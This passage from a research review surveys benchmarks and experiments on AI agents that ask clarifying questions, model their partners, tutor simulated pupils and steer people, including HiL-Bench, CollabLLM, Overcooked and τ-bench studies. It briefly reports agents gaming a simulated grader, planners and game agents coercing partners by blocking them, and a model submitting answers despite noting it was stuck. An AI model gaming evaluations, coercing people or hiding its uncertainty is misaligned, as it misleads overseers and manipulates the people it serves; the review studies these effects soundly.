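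A separate experiment made asking questions optional and mixed complete reports with shortened ones. Under neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports. When told that success depended on asking, it missed only 18% and asked needlessly on 3% of the complete ones. Given the same instructions, Llama asked questions on 94% of the shortened reports and 93% of the complete ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the instructions, even though it had gathered plenty of information when forced to ask.

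In those tests the gap is in the request itself. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) uses harder cases in which most gaps appear only once the agent has started work. Annotators put three to five gaps in each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. For example, a task might ask for a count of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The agent can ask questions through a tool named ask_human, which uses a language model to compare each question with a list of the gaps. The tool returns the missing information if the question matches a gap, and "irrelevant question" if it doesn't.

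An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the benchmark also penalises unnecessary questions. Precision $P$ is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, recall $R$ is the share of gaps it resolves, and the score is

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five gaps, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%.

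The next table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then when it had to ask for the missing parts.

| Model | Database, informed | Database, must ask | Programming, informed | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
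| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

An agent fails a task if it leaves even one gap unresolved, so it can resolve most gaps and still fail many tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If its success on each gap were independent of the others, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task about 14% of the time on a single attempt.

Agents also don't always ask about the gaps they notice. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often acted on a wrong assumption without any sign of doubt. These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. After Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training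 on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

The capability gap on these tasks again depends on what the designer treats as delicate. If only beliefs and preferences are delicate, an influence-blind agent still has a reason to call ask_human and could match an influence-aware agent's score, so the gap would be about zero. If everything the partner says is delicate, the influence-blind agent has no reason to ask. An agent that never asked would solve almost none of the tasks, because Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. For Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks, the gap could then be nearly 39 points.

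### Asking in a way that gets an answer

The ask_human tool can answer any question, however many an agent asks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues paid more attention to what a user can answer. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the user didn't know, and Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and then asked mostly about how the program should behave. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged four questions per problem and got almost as much information as Qwen 3 Coder did with six. Vijayvargiya and colleagues warn that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real users, who might well stop answering before the sixth question.

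*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulates travellers who hint at their preferences, so the agent has to work out what they mean. One who wants a direct flight might mention a packed schedule and a wish to spend little time in transit. The traveller gives a hint when the agent asks about the right subject, or volunteers one after several turns without progress. The agent then chooses from a list of flights, hotels and other options. It scores 1 for the best option, 0.8 for any other option that satisfies every preference, and 0 for the rest.

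When each agent could give only one answer per category, GPT-4o had the best average score, 0.33. Claude Sonnet 4 learned the most preferences, 34%, including 8% that the traveller volunteered. Volunteered hints helped weaker agents most. Qwen3-8B learned 29% of the preferences, about as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more than half of those came without a successful question. A simulated partner that volunteers preferences can therefore make it hard to tell an agent that asks well from one that hardly asks.

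Scoring can also hide how little an agent has learned about the traveller's preferences. When agents could submit several options and keep the best score, GPT-4o's average rose to 0.71, the highest of any model, although it learned only 15% of the preferences. Claude Sonnet 4 learned 42% and scored 0.61. An agent that can submit several options has less need to understand the traveller, so the measured capability gap would probably shrink.

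### Finding the person who knows

In all these tests the agent has one person to ask. In an organisation it may have to find out who holds a fact and who has the authority to act on it. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (Hsu and Lu, 2026) adapts 18 retail tasks from τ-bench to test this under three conditions. In the first, the agent has the shop's tools itself. In the second, a single simulated colleague has all of them, and the agent knows this. In the third, the tools are spread over six colleagues with uninformative names such as Aster and Boreal, and the agent has to discover who can do what.

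Across four models, average success was 83% with direct access, 74% with one colleague and 45% with six. GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 63 points when the number of colleagues rose from one to six. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest model, fell by 11 points, a drop that chance could explain.

Agents were better at finding the right colleague than at getting that colleague to act. Every model contacted the right colleague at least 62% of the time, but GPT-5.2 got the right one to act only 27% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 75%. In 72 of the 118 failures with six colleagues, the agent had approached a colleague who held a necessary fact but never obtained it. Hsu and Lu couldn't tell whether the agent had asked badly or the colleague, also a language model, had answered badly, so these apparent failures of influence may not be the agent's fault.

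The colleagues were also less helpful than most real ones. They never referred the agent to anyone else, so asking the wrong person didn't help it find the right one. In a real office, somebody would usually say "ask Elara", so the loss from not knowing whom to ask might be much smaller.

### Pupils who already know the answer

An agent whose objective protects people's beliefs from change has no reason to teach, but it may still write accurate explanations. The useful comparison for teaching is therefore between a tutor that adapts to the pupil and one that only explains the subject correctly.

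*EducationQ* (2025) measures teaching with simulated pupils. The pupil takes a test before and after talking with the tutor, and the score is the rise in the share of correct answers. The questions come from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two hard exams for language models. This is a sensible way to measure teaching if the pupil learns roughly as a person would.

A language model that already knows the answer doesn't respond to teaching the way a real student does. Suppose it plays a child who adds 1/2 and 1/3 by adding the tops and the bottoms, which gives 2/5. The model can work out that the answer is 5/6, and makes the mistake only because it was instructed to. Almost any sign of teaching can then prompt it to stop. A careful explanation, a muddled one and "Are you sure?" might all produce 5/6 on the next test, while a real child might follow a perfect explanation and still get the next sum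 wrong. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that it is hard to make language models follow the usual human pattern, in which practice brings quick improvement at first and slower improvement later.

Such a pupil could hide the capability gap completely. If real pupils scored 70% after lessons from an adaptive tutor and 55% after a correct but unadapted explanation, the gap would be 15 points. A simulated pupil that drops its mistakes after either lesson might score 95% both times, for a gap of zero. A pupil instructed to stay confused until the tutor asks about the misconception could instead exaggerate the gap, because it rewards that one move. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) points out that the same simulated pupil may be used both to train a tutor and to grade it. The tutor could then get a high grade by learning to exploit the pupil's quirks.

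*EducationQ* may avoid some of this, because its questions are hard enough that many models get them wrong without pretending. But a model that fails a graduate-level physics question may need quite different help from a child who misadds fractions.

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a simulation needs an explicit account of what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes. *StudentSim* (2026) instead trained its simulator on records of real students' behaviour, then used it to train a tutor. Expert raters found that tutor more accurate and more personalised than one trained with an ordinary role-playing model, but they were judging the quality of the tutoring, not whether students learn more from it.

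### Trials with real pupils

*Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) says that most published evaluations of AI tutors rely on simulation, expert ratings or automatic measures. One exception is *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), in which the LearnLM Team at Google and the teaching platform Eedi ran a randomised trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. The pupils got help in text chats on a mathematics platform. Those supported by LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topics, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors alone.

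This outcome is a much better measure than a simulated post-test because the pupils had to apply what they had learned to unfamiliar problems. The trial was small and exploratory, so the 5.5-point difference is uncertain.

A much larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), involved 7,200 students over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the tools improved results in supervised, in-person exams, where students couldn't get an AI to answer for them. The paper also cites earlier evidence that students can do worse with generic chatbots. How people deploy a tutor may therefore matter as much as which model it uses.

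Neither trial measures the capability gap. The British trial compares AI support with human tutors, and the university trial tests whole tools that instructors designed. An experimenter could come closer to measuring it by giving some pupils a tutor that adapts its explanations to them and giving others the same model restricted to accurate, standard explanations. Both groups would have equal time and take the same exam. The restricted tutor would still have the usual weakness of a scripted blind control.

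### Colleagues, robots and delegation

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) places an agent in a simulated software company where language models play its colleagues. Of the 175 tasks, 79 involve the company's chat system. In one, the agent has to get a project's requirements from a simulated project manager. *TheMCPCompany* (2025), which builds on this benchmark, explains that a program checks several points in each task and gives partial credit. In principle, a check on an intermediate step can show whether an agent failed because it never got what it needed from a colleague or because it got it and then made a technical mistake.

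The colleagues are sometimes usefully awkward. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a case in which the agent needed approval from a colleague named Sarah, who replied with a question. But *WorkWorlds* (2026) points out that each task creates or resets its own environment, so relationships don't last. If an agent pesters Sarah in one task, she will be just as willing to help in the next. Tact is useful mostly over time, so these tasks probably understate its value. The agent also starts with a description of who works where, so it doesn't have to do the search that Hsu and Lu tested.

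A newer benchmark, *AutoBuddy* (2026), generates a whole organisation, including job histories, projects and access rights, and tests whether an agent can discover work that needs doing. Colleagues make requests of the agent, and an automatic check confirms that each request includes the details needed for the correct outcome, such as a message's recipients. This makes the grading fairer but removes a common reason for the agent to ask colleagues follow-up questions.

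*PARTNR* (2024) includes trials with real people on household tasks in simulated homes. It has 100,000 tasks across 60 houses. In the trials, people worked alone, with another person, or with a robot directed by a language model. Two people outperformed one, which *PARTNR* takes as a sign that language models could be better partners. The comparison shows that a good partner helps on these tasks, but not how much of that help comes from anticipating what the other person will do, because a human partner and a robot also differ in ordinary competence.

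None of these benchmarks properly tests delegation to people. To delegate well, an agent has to choose someone suitable, explain the job, notice when it is going wrong, and decide whether to step in. *TheAgentCompany* and Hsu and Lu's tasks cover parts of this, but with simulated colleagues, whereas real ones might misunderstand the job, put it off or say it was finished when it wasn't. *PARTNR* includes real people, but varying the partner doesn't show whether an agent handed over the right work. A direct test would give an agent several real workers with different skills and a project too large to finish alone, then score the finished project. For a blind control, the workers could receive the same jobs in a fixed order with standard written instructions.

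## Experiments that compare agents with and without a model of their partner

To test how much an agent gains by anticipating people, researchers can compare a version that has a model of its partner with one that doesn't. They did this with self-driving cars and cooking games before they did it with language agents. These experiments come closer to measuring the capability gap than benchmark scores do, though none measures it cleanly.

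### Predicting a partner and predicting one's effect

A model of a partner can predict what the partner will do next. It can also predict what the partner would do in response to each action the agent might take. If $x$ is the situation so far, $a$ is the agent's action and $h$ is the partner's next action, these predictions are

$$P(h \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad P(h \mid x, \text{do}(a))$$

where $\text{do}(a)$ means that the agent chooses $a$.

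Suppose again that John Smith switches off airplane mode 90% of the time if the agent asks and 10% of the time if it stays silent, and that agents ask in half of these calls. A prediction that he has a 50% chance of switching it off will be accurate on average over thousands of calls, but it gives an agent no reason to ask. An influence-aware agent needs the separate figures of 90% and 10%, though an influence-blind agent can still use the 50% figure, for example to decide whether to prepare for a longer call.

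### Cars that expect drivers to react

Self-driving cars usually predict where other cars will go and then plan to stay out of their way. According to *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), the prediction can be as simple as assuming a driver will keep the same speed, or as complicated as a model learned from human driving. Even with a very accurate prediction, the car doesn't account for its influence on other drivers if the predicted path stays the same whatever the car does.

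Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead let the predicted path depend on the car's own plan. They assumed that the driver tries to maximise a reward $R_H$, which they estimated from human driving. For any plan $u_R$ that the car considers, starting from situation $x_0$, the driver's predicted response is

$$u_H^*(x_0, u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0, u_R, u_H)$$

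The car then picks the plan that maximises its own reward, $R_R(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0, u_R))$. A later overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, calls this a leader–follower game in which the car leads.

In a lane-change example from Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle merges behind, while a car that expects the driver to brake merges ahead. The second car also used tactics that nobody had programmed, blocking two lanes to get a driver to move to a third and backing up slightly at a junction to get a driver to go first. A user study suggested that such plans can change people's driving as intended.

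The car that merges behind is close to a formal influence-blind agent. It keeps the same reward and differs only in replacing the driver's response $u_H^*(x_0, u_R)$ with a fixed path. A path-specific objective that treats the driver's actions as delicate makes the same replacement, using the fixed path as its default. A designer can do this easily in a planning program, where the driver's response is a separate term, but nobody can identify such a term in a language model.

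The gap also depends on whose interests the score includes. A car that merges ahead saves time partly by making another driver brake, so the influence-aware car's advantage would shrink if the score counted that driver's delay. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* observes that cars became more aggressive as planners accounted for this kind of interaction, and proposes adding courtesy to the objective.

### Overcooked agents trained with human data

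In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) chose a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* because it takes more coordination than braking for a merging car. Two cooks share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it for 20 points. The cooks can get in each other's way, and in one kitchen neither can deliver a soup alone.

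Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first trained with copies of itself, the second with a varied population of AI agents, and the third mainly with a simulated person. The simulated person was a small neural network that had learned to copy human moves from about eight recorded games per kitchen. All three agents used the same learning algorithm and reward function.

Carroll and colleagues then had 60 people each play with one of the agents in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the simulated person scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference between agents was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but smaller than in tests with a simulated partner. They suspect that people learn to work around an agent's habits, which their simulated person couldn't do.

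The agents trained with copies of themselves had learned habits that worked only with a copy. In one kitchen, they used only the top pot, and when a person filled the bottom pot, they waited for a soup that never came. In another, they always tried to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

The experiment tests how much it helps to train with a realistic partner. It does not compare influence-aware agents with influence-blind ones, because all three agents had an incentive to influence their partners. During self-play, an agent's moves changed what its copy did next, and the copy's moves changed the score. The agents that did worse had learned to influence partners that behaved differently from the ones they were tested with.

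Carroll and colleagues also consider another explanation. Their simulated person behaved more randomly than a trained agent, so training with it may have prepared an agent for more situations, whether or not it resembled a person. They doubt this, partly because training with a varied population should also make an agent more robust, but that training didn't help much.

An inaccurate model of the partner can make an agent perform worse. In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tested programs that plan ahead, as the cars do. A planner that knew exactly how its simulated partner would act did better than one that expected an ideal partner, but a planner with a slightly wrong model sometimes got stuck in a loop and did much worse. The measured capability gap can therefore be negative when the "aware" agent has a poor model, even though a better model would help it a lot.

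### Agents trained to steer their partners

In Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, an agent could do well by adapting to whatever the person did. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) uses *Overcooked* tasks in which the person had to act differently for the team to do well. For example, a soup earned double if the human partner delivered it, or if it contained only tomatoes. People used to the standard game had no reason to prefer either.

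The agents learned entirely from recorded games between people, using offline reinforcement learning, which can combine parts of different games. In some recordings a player put a plate on a counter, and in others a player picked up a plate that happened to be nearby. The agent learned to leave a plate beside its partner. In one game the partner then dropped an onion, picked up the plate and served the soup, a sequence that did not appear in the recordings.

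Ten people tested the agents, with 30 games for each agent in each kitchen. The agent trained this way earned more points than an agent that only copied the recorded moves. The copying agent is a control that is influence-blind in the formal sense, because its training rewarded it for matching recorded moves and nothing a partner did could change that reward. But the people it copied were playing for other goals, so its training also gave it no preference for tomatoes, which must account for some of the difference in points.

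Hong and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison in two other kitchens, where players could block each other's way. This time, one player in each recorded game knew that tomato soup earned double and the other didn't. All the new agents learned from these recordings and differed in what they knew about their partner:

| Agent | Information about the partner | Points with people |
|---|---|---|
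| Copying agent | Current situation only | Low |
| Standard agent | Current situation only | Low |
| Memory agent | Recent moves | Much higher |
| Strategy agent | Recent moves, summarised as an estimate of the partner's strategy | Highest |

The strategy agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions, then go back to its own work once the partner headed for the tomatoes. By Akbulut and colleagues' distinctions, this blocking is closer to coercion than persuasion because it removes an option.

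The memory and strategy agents had the same information, so the difference between them comes from how they represented it. Both had trained to earn points, like the standard agent, which gave them an incentive to influence the partner. Removing the strategy estimate therefore measures the value of that estimate, which is only part of the capability gap.

The most useful check in the study replaced the people with a program that always went for the onions and ignored the agent. All the agents then earned about the same. This suggests that the strategy agent's advantage with people didn't come from being better at cooking alone. The same check could improve almost any measurement of the gap. If $D_{\text{people}}$ is the difference between two agents with people and $D_{\text{fixed}}$ is the difference with a partner that nobody can influence, then

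$$D_{\text{people}} - D_{\text{fixed}}$$

removes differences in general skill.

However, a partner who always goes for the onions is also very easy to predict, so the check removes the benefit of predicting a partner along with the benefit of influencing one. Replaying a real person's recorded moves would separate the two better, because the moves would vary, so predicting them would still help, but the agent couldn't change them. The replay would fail if the agent blocked the recorded player's path.

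The copying agent is also a weaker blind control in these kitchens than it looks, because the informed players had a reason to steer their partners and an agent that copied them would sometimes do the same. Hong and colleagues also report that teams scored more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. They attribute this to the partner's change of strategy, but some of the increase could come from the time it takes to make the first soup. With only ten people, the size of any effect is uncertain.

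### A preview of the partner's reaction

Language agents can predict people by writing out a prediction, so they don't need recorded games. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Social World Models* on Sotopia's hard tasks, using its 0-to-10 goal score.

The agent first drafts a reply or other action. A model then predicts what would happen next, including how the other character might interpret the draft and respond. The agent revises its draft after seeing this prediction. In the comparison condition, the agent acts without the prediction. GPT-4o plays the partner in both conditions, which avoids the problems of self-play.

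Four models each served as the agent and as the predictor, with 100 simulated conversations per test. The predictions raised the goal score in most pairings, by up to 18%, but made no difference or lowered it in others. With o1 as the agent and o3 as the predictor, the improvement was larger in competitive tasks than in cooperative ones, probably because a partner who already wants the same result needs less persuading.

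A model can be much better at predicting than at acting on predictions. On its own, Llama 4 scored 4.52 as an agent, compared with 6.04 for GPT-4.1, but the two were almost equal as sources of predictions, with scores of 6.36 and 6.34. Llama 4 as an agent also didn't always benefit from predictions that helped other models.

Of all the language-agent experiments, this one most directly tests whether an agent benefits from predicting its own effect, because each prediction is about a particular draft. However, the agent with predictions also gets a second attempt and a reminder to pursue its goal, which the comparison agent does not. When o3 makes predictions for a weaker agent, that agent also gets help from a better model. A fairer control would let the agent revise its draft without a prediction, or with a prediction about something irrelevant.

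Zhou, Liu and colleagues did compare their approach with other methods that use extra computation, but on a different kind of problem. In *ParaToMi*, a model reads short stories in which people move objects around, then answers a question about where someone thinks an object is. Structured notes on what each character saw and believed raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82% to 91%. Several methods that used more model calls did worse, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. But these questions test only whether a model understands what people believe. The model's answers can't affect the characters, so an influence-blind agent could do just as well.

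The same distinction applies to SOTOPIA-ToM, a 2026 benchmark of how agents handle private information in conversations. Zhou, Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that prompting agents to consider others' mental states improves how they manage information. An agent that keeps a secret because it knows who is listening has used a model of its partner, but it may not have predicted how the partner would react.

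### Training agents to describe mental states

Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, also used Sotopia, but asked the agent to describe mental states before each reply. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others believe, want or feel. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket. One wants to keep it and the other wants to share. The agent might write that its friend is cold and uncomfortable.

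The trained agent, ToMA, learned from its own simulated conversations. Given a conversation of at most four turns, the model wrote two descriptions of mental states and two possible replies for each. A program then simulated up to four more turns with another model as the partner, and a judge scored how well both sides achieved their goals. Pairs of descriptions and replies that averaged at least 9 out of 10 became training examples. If no pair reached 9, the highest-scoring pair became one.

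Hwang and colleagues compared five versions of each of three small models. The table shows the average goal scores on hard tasks.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, describes mental states | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
| Trained on replies only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on descriptions only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
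| Trained on both (ToMA) | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

Asking a model to describe mental states raised its score by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The model had no special training in either case, so the gain comes from the descriptions or from the extra thinking involved in writing them.

ToMA scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the version trained on replies alone. The difference shows the benefit of also learning to describe what the partner thinks. The reply-only version can't serve as an influence-blind agent, because its training replies came from simulated conversations in which the partner reacted well, so it could learn to influence partners without describing their thoughts.

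These scores come from self-play, so the partner changed along with the agent. Hwang and colleagues also tested ToMA with untrained partners of four sizes and compared it with the untrained version that describes mental states. In self-play, ToMA outscored that version by 0.61 points for the 3B model and 0.46 for the 7B model. Averaged over the four untrained partners, the 7B model's advantage fell to about 0.27 and the 3B model's disappeared (−0.08). Repeated runs of the main tests varied by about 0.13 points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

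Some of the missing benefit went to the partner. When the 3B version of ToMA replaced the untrained version, its partners' average goal score rose by about 0.35 points. The training had rewarded conversations that went well for both sides, so it may have taught the agent to make concessions. Reaching a compromise takes some skill at influencing people, but the agent's own goal score may not reflect that skill.

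As in the previous study, the benefit was larger when the characters' goals conflicted. ToMA also kept improving as the limit on conversation length rose from five turns to 20, while the untrained model got worse because it repeated the same arguments. Four language-model judges broadly agreed on the ranking of the versions. But every partner was a language model, so the experiment didn't test whether describing mental states would help with people.

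### Rewarding what happens later in the conversation

A description of the partner's thoughts helps an agent whose goal is already to influence someone. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead changed what the agent is rewarded for. Developers usually train chatbots on ratings of single replies, so a reply that looks complete scores well even if it rests on a wrong guess about what the user wants. *CollabLLM* scored each reply by simulating how the conversation would continue.

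If $t_{1:j}$ is the conversation up to and including a reply, $g$ is the user's goal and $t^f$ is a simulated continuation, then the reply's reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t^f \sim P(t^f \mid t_{1:j})}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f \mid g)\right]$$

The score $R^*$ combines task success with a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation is, then subtracts a penalty for length. The setting $w$ is the maximum number of turns in the continuation. GPT-4o-mini plays the user.

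In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The ordinary assistant writes the code at once, but its code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't ask for. Another reply asks the user about these choices first. A helpfulness judge preferred the code. A task-completion check gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question wasn't code. The reward based on simulated future turns was much higher for the question, because the user's answer led to a correct function.

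Wu and colleagues compared values of $w$ on a writing task, keeping the rest of the reward the same. With $w = 0$, the reward depends only on the reply itself. With $w = 1$, 2 or 3, it also depends on how the simulated user responds and what the assistant does next. Looking ahead generally improved the finished documents, reduced the number of words used and made the conversations more interactive. Wu and colleagues chose $w = 2$ as a good balance between these gains and the extra computation.

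Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to removing the incentive to influence a partner from a language model's training. With $w = 0$, the reward for a reply does not depend on anything the user later says or does. However, like the overseer in MONA, the judge may still reward a question because it predicts that the question will help, which makes the gap look smaller.

The gap between the two settings could also look larger because it includes the benefit of ordinary planning. Looking ahead also rewards a reply for helping the assistant's own later work, such as an outline that improves its next draft even if the user never reads the outline. The $w = 0$ version gets no credit for that help either.

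Wu and colleagues also tested their assistant with 201 people, who each wrote a blog post, personal statement or piece of creative writing over at least eight turns. They compared it with the same Llama-3.1-8B model without this training and with a version instructed to ask more questions. The participants did not use the $w = 0$ assistant.

The trained assistant raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and took 10.4% less time than the untrained model. It also took 15.6% less time than the version told to ask questions. One participant said that version "asked me the same questions over and over". About 57% of participants rated the trained assistant's document very good, compared with 39% for the untrained model's.

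These results are encouraging because an assistant trained with a simulated user also worked better with real ones. But the assistants differed in their whole training programme, not just in whether they looked ahead. The participants also rated their own documents, so an assistant that made them feel good about their writing could have raised the ratings without improving the writing.

Training can also leave an agent with habits, such as asking questions, that it applies whether or not they help. After the assistant had been trained on coding tasks, Wu and colleagues gave it reading questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the untrained model. But it answered only 72% of the clear questions directly, as it should have, compared with 90% for the untrained model.

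### What remains after removing a partner model

The two experiments on Sotopia remove a written prediction or description, but the language model may still anticipate people without it. The measured difference can therefore be much smaller than the capability gap. Suppose, as before, that an influence-aware agent repairs 70 phones out of 100 and a truly influence-blind one repairs 55, a gap of 15 points. If the aware agent loses only its written predictions about the customer, it might repair 67, because it still chooses its words for their effect. The measured difference would then be only three points.

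Some of those three points might also come from the extra thinking rather than from predicting the customer. If writing an equally long note about the phone would have raised the score from 67 to 69, predicting the customer added only one point. So the same measurement can understate the total gap and overstate how much of it comes from the predictions.

One way to check for this is to swap predictions between conversations, so that the agent receives a prediction of the right length and style but about somebody else's reaction. If that helped almost as much as the correct prediction, most of the benefit would come from the extra step. Neither Sotopia experiment reports such a test.

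A better experiment would also separate predicting what the customer is likely to do next from predicting how the customer would respond to each possible message. Both agents could get accurate forecasts of the first kind, and only one could get forecasts of the second. Any difference between their results would then come from predicting one's effect on a partner. Zhou, Liu and colleagues already generate forecasts for a particular draft message, so a version of their set-up could do this fairly easily. The agent without those forecasts would still act on its existing habits, so even this comparison would measure only part of the gap.

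### Has anyone trained an influence-blind collaborator?

None of these experiments trains an agent on a path-specific objective and then tests it on a task that needs a partner. The closest example of deliberate training is Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, but it could do well without changing its users.

A few of the comparison agents meet the formal definition of influence-blind. Training did not reward Hong and colleagues' copying agent, which played with real people, for anything its partner did. It also did not reward the $w = 0$ version of Wu and colleagues' assistant, which worked with a simulated user, for the user's later replies. Neither comparison isolates the capability gap, because each agent differs from its influence-aware counterpart in other important ways.

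A cleaner experiment could adapt the set-up in *CollabLLM* by training two copies of a model with the same number of simulated future turns and the same scoring method. The simulated user would respond to the first copy's actual message, but for the second copy it would respond to a neutral default, such as "I'm working on it". The second copy's later turns would still build on what it had written, so it could learn to plan its own work but would not be rewarded for changing what the user does.

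During the second copy's training, the simulated user wouldn't see the assistant's questions, so if the assistant asked whether a blog post should be formal or casual, it would get no answer. Learning from such conversations might damage more than the assistant's incentive to influence people. After comparing the copies on tasks without a partner, the experimenter could give both the same writing tasks with real people and have someone else judge the documents.

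## Simulated and real people compared on the same tasks

Most of the benchmarks so far use simulated partners, so their scores apply to real people only if agents do about as well with both. A direct test replaces the simulator with a person and keeps the agent, tasks and scoring the same. Two studies did this in 2026 with τ-bench, a set of retail and airline tasks in which a language model normally plays the customer.

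### The whole benchmark with human customers

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with the agent, ended the conversation when the task seemed finished, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered every task, which produced 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Zhou and colleagues also ran it with 31 simulated customers, each played by a different language model.

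The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators. The highest of the 31 results was 77.8%, so the simulators' typical overstatement of the agent's success rate is smaller than 14 points. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users or seem human than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, since a simulated customer that loses track of its request can make the agent fail.

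Conversations with simulated and human customers looked quite different. In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave both in a full sentence and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight. The table shows how often some features appeared in customers' messages.

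| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains "please", "thanks" or similar | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to volunteer more detail. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, averaged 4.8 order numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers per message, compared with 2.6 for people. An agent serving such a customer needs to ask fewer questions.

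People and simulators also reacted differently when something went wrong. When the agent in an airline task looked up the wrong reservation, the human participant replied "Wrong reservation" twice. In a similar mix-up with GPT-4o as the customer, GPT-4o apologised, said it didn't know which reservation was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the one that didn't match anyway.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in "easy mode". That is a reasonable explanation for the higher success rates, but they didn't vary one behaviour at a time, so it's unclear how much politeness, extra detail and patience each contribute.

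### The User-Sim Index

To compare all 31 simulators, Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer asks for or gives clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. A program measures features of each kind, such as the share of polite messages, mostly by matching words and patterns. If a feature has the value $M$ for a simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

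$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100$$

A score of 100 means the two values are equal. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness (15.3% against 49.0%) but 7 for short messages (29.0% against 1.0%). Each behaviour score is the average of its feature scores.

The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five difficulty levels and calculate the calibration error

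$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\hat p_{\text{sim}}(b) - \hat p_{\text{people}}(b)\,\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks are at level $b$, and $\hat p$ is the agent's success rate at that level. This can reveal errors that an overall average hides. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. If the agent succeeds on 90% and 30% of them with a simulator but on 80% and 40% with people, both averages are 60%, but the calibration error is 10 points. The score used in the index is 100 minus the error in percentage points.

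The sixth score compares simulators' survey answers with people's. The index is the average of all six.

| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | HumanLM-opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 | 30.1 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 | 19.5 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 | 38.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 | 50.7 |
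| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 | 80.8 |
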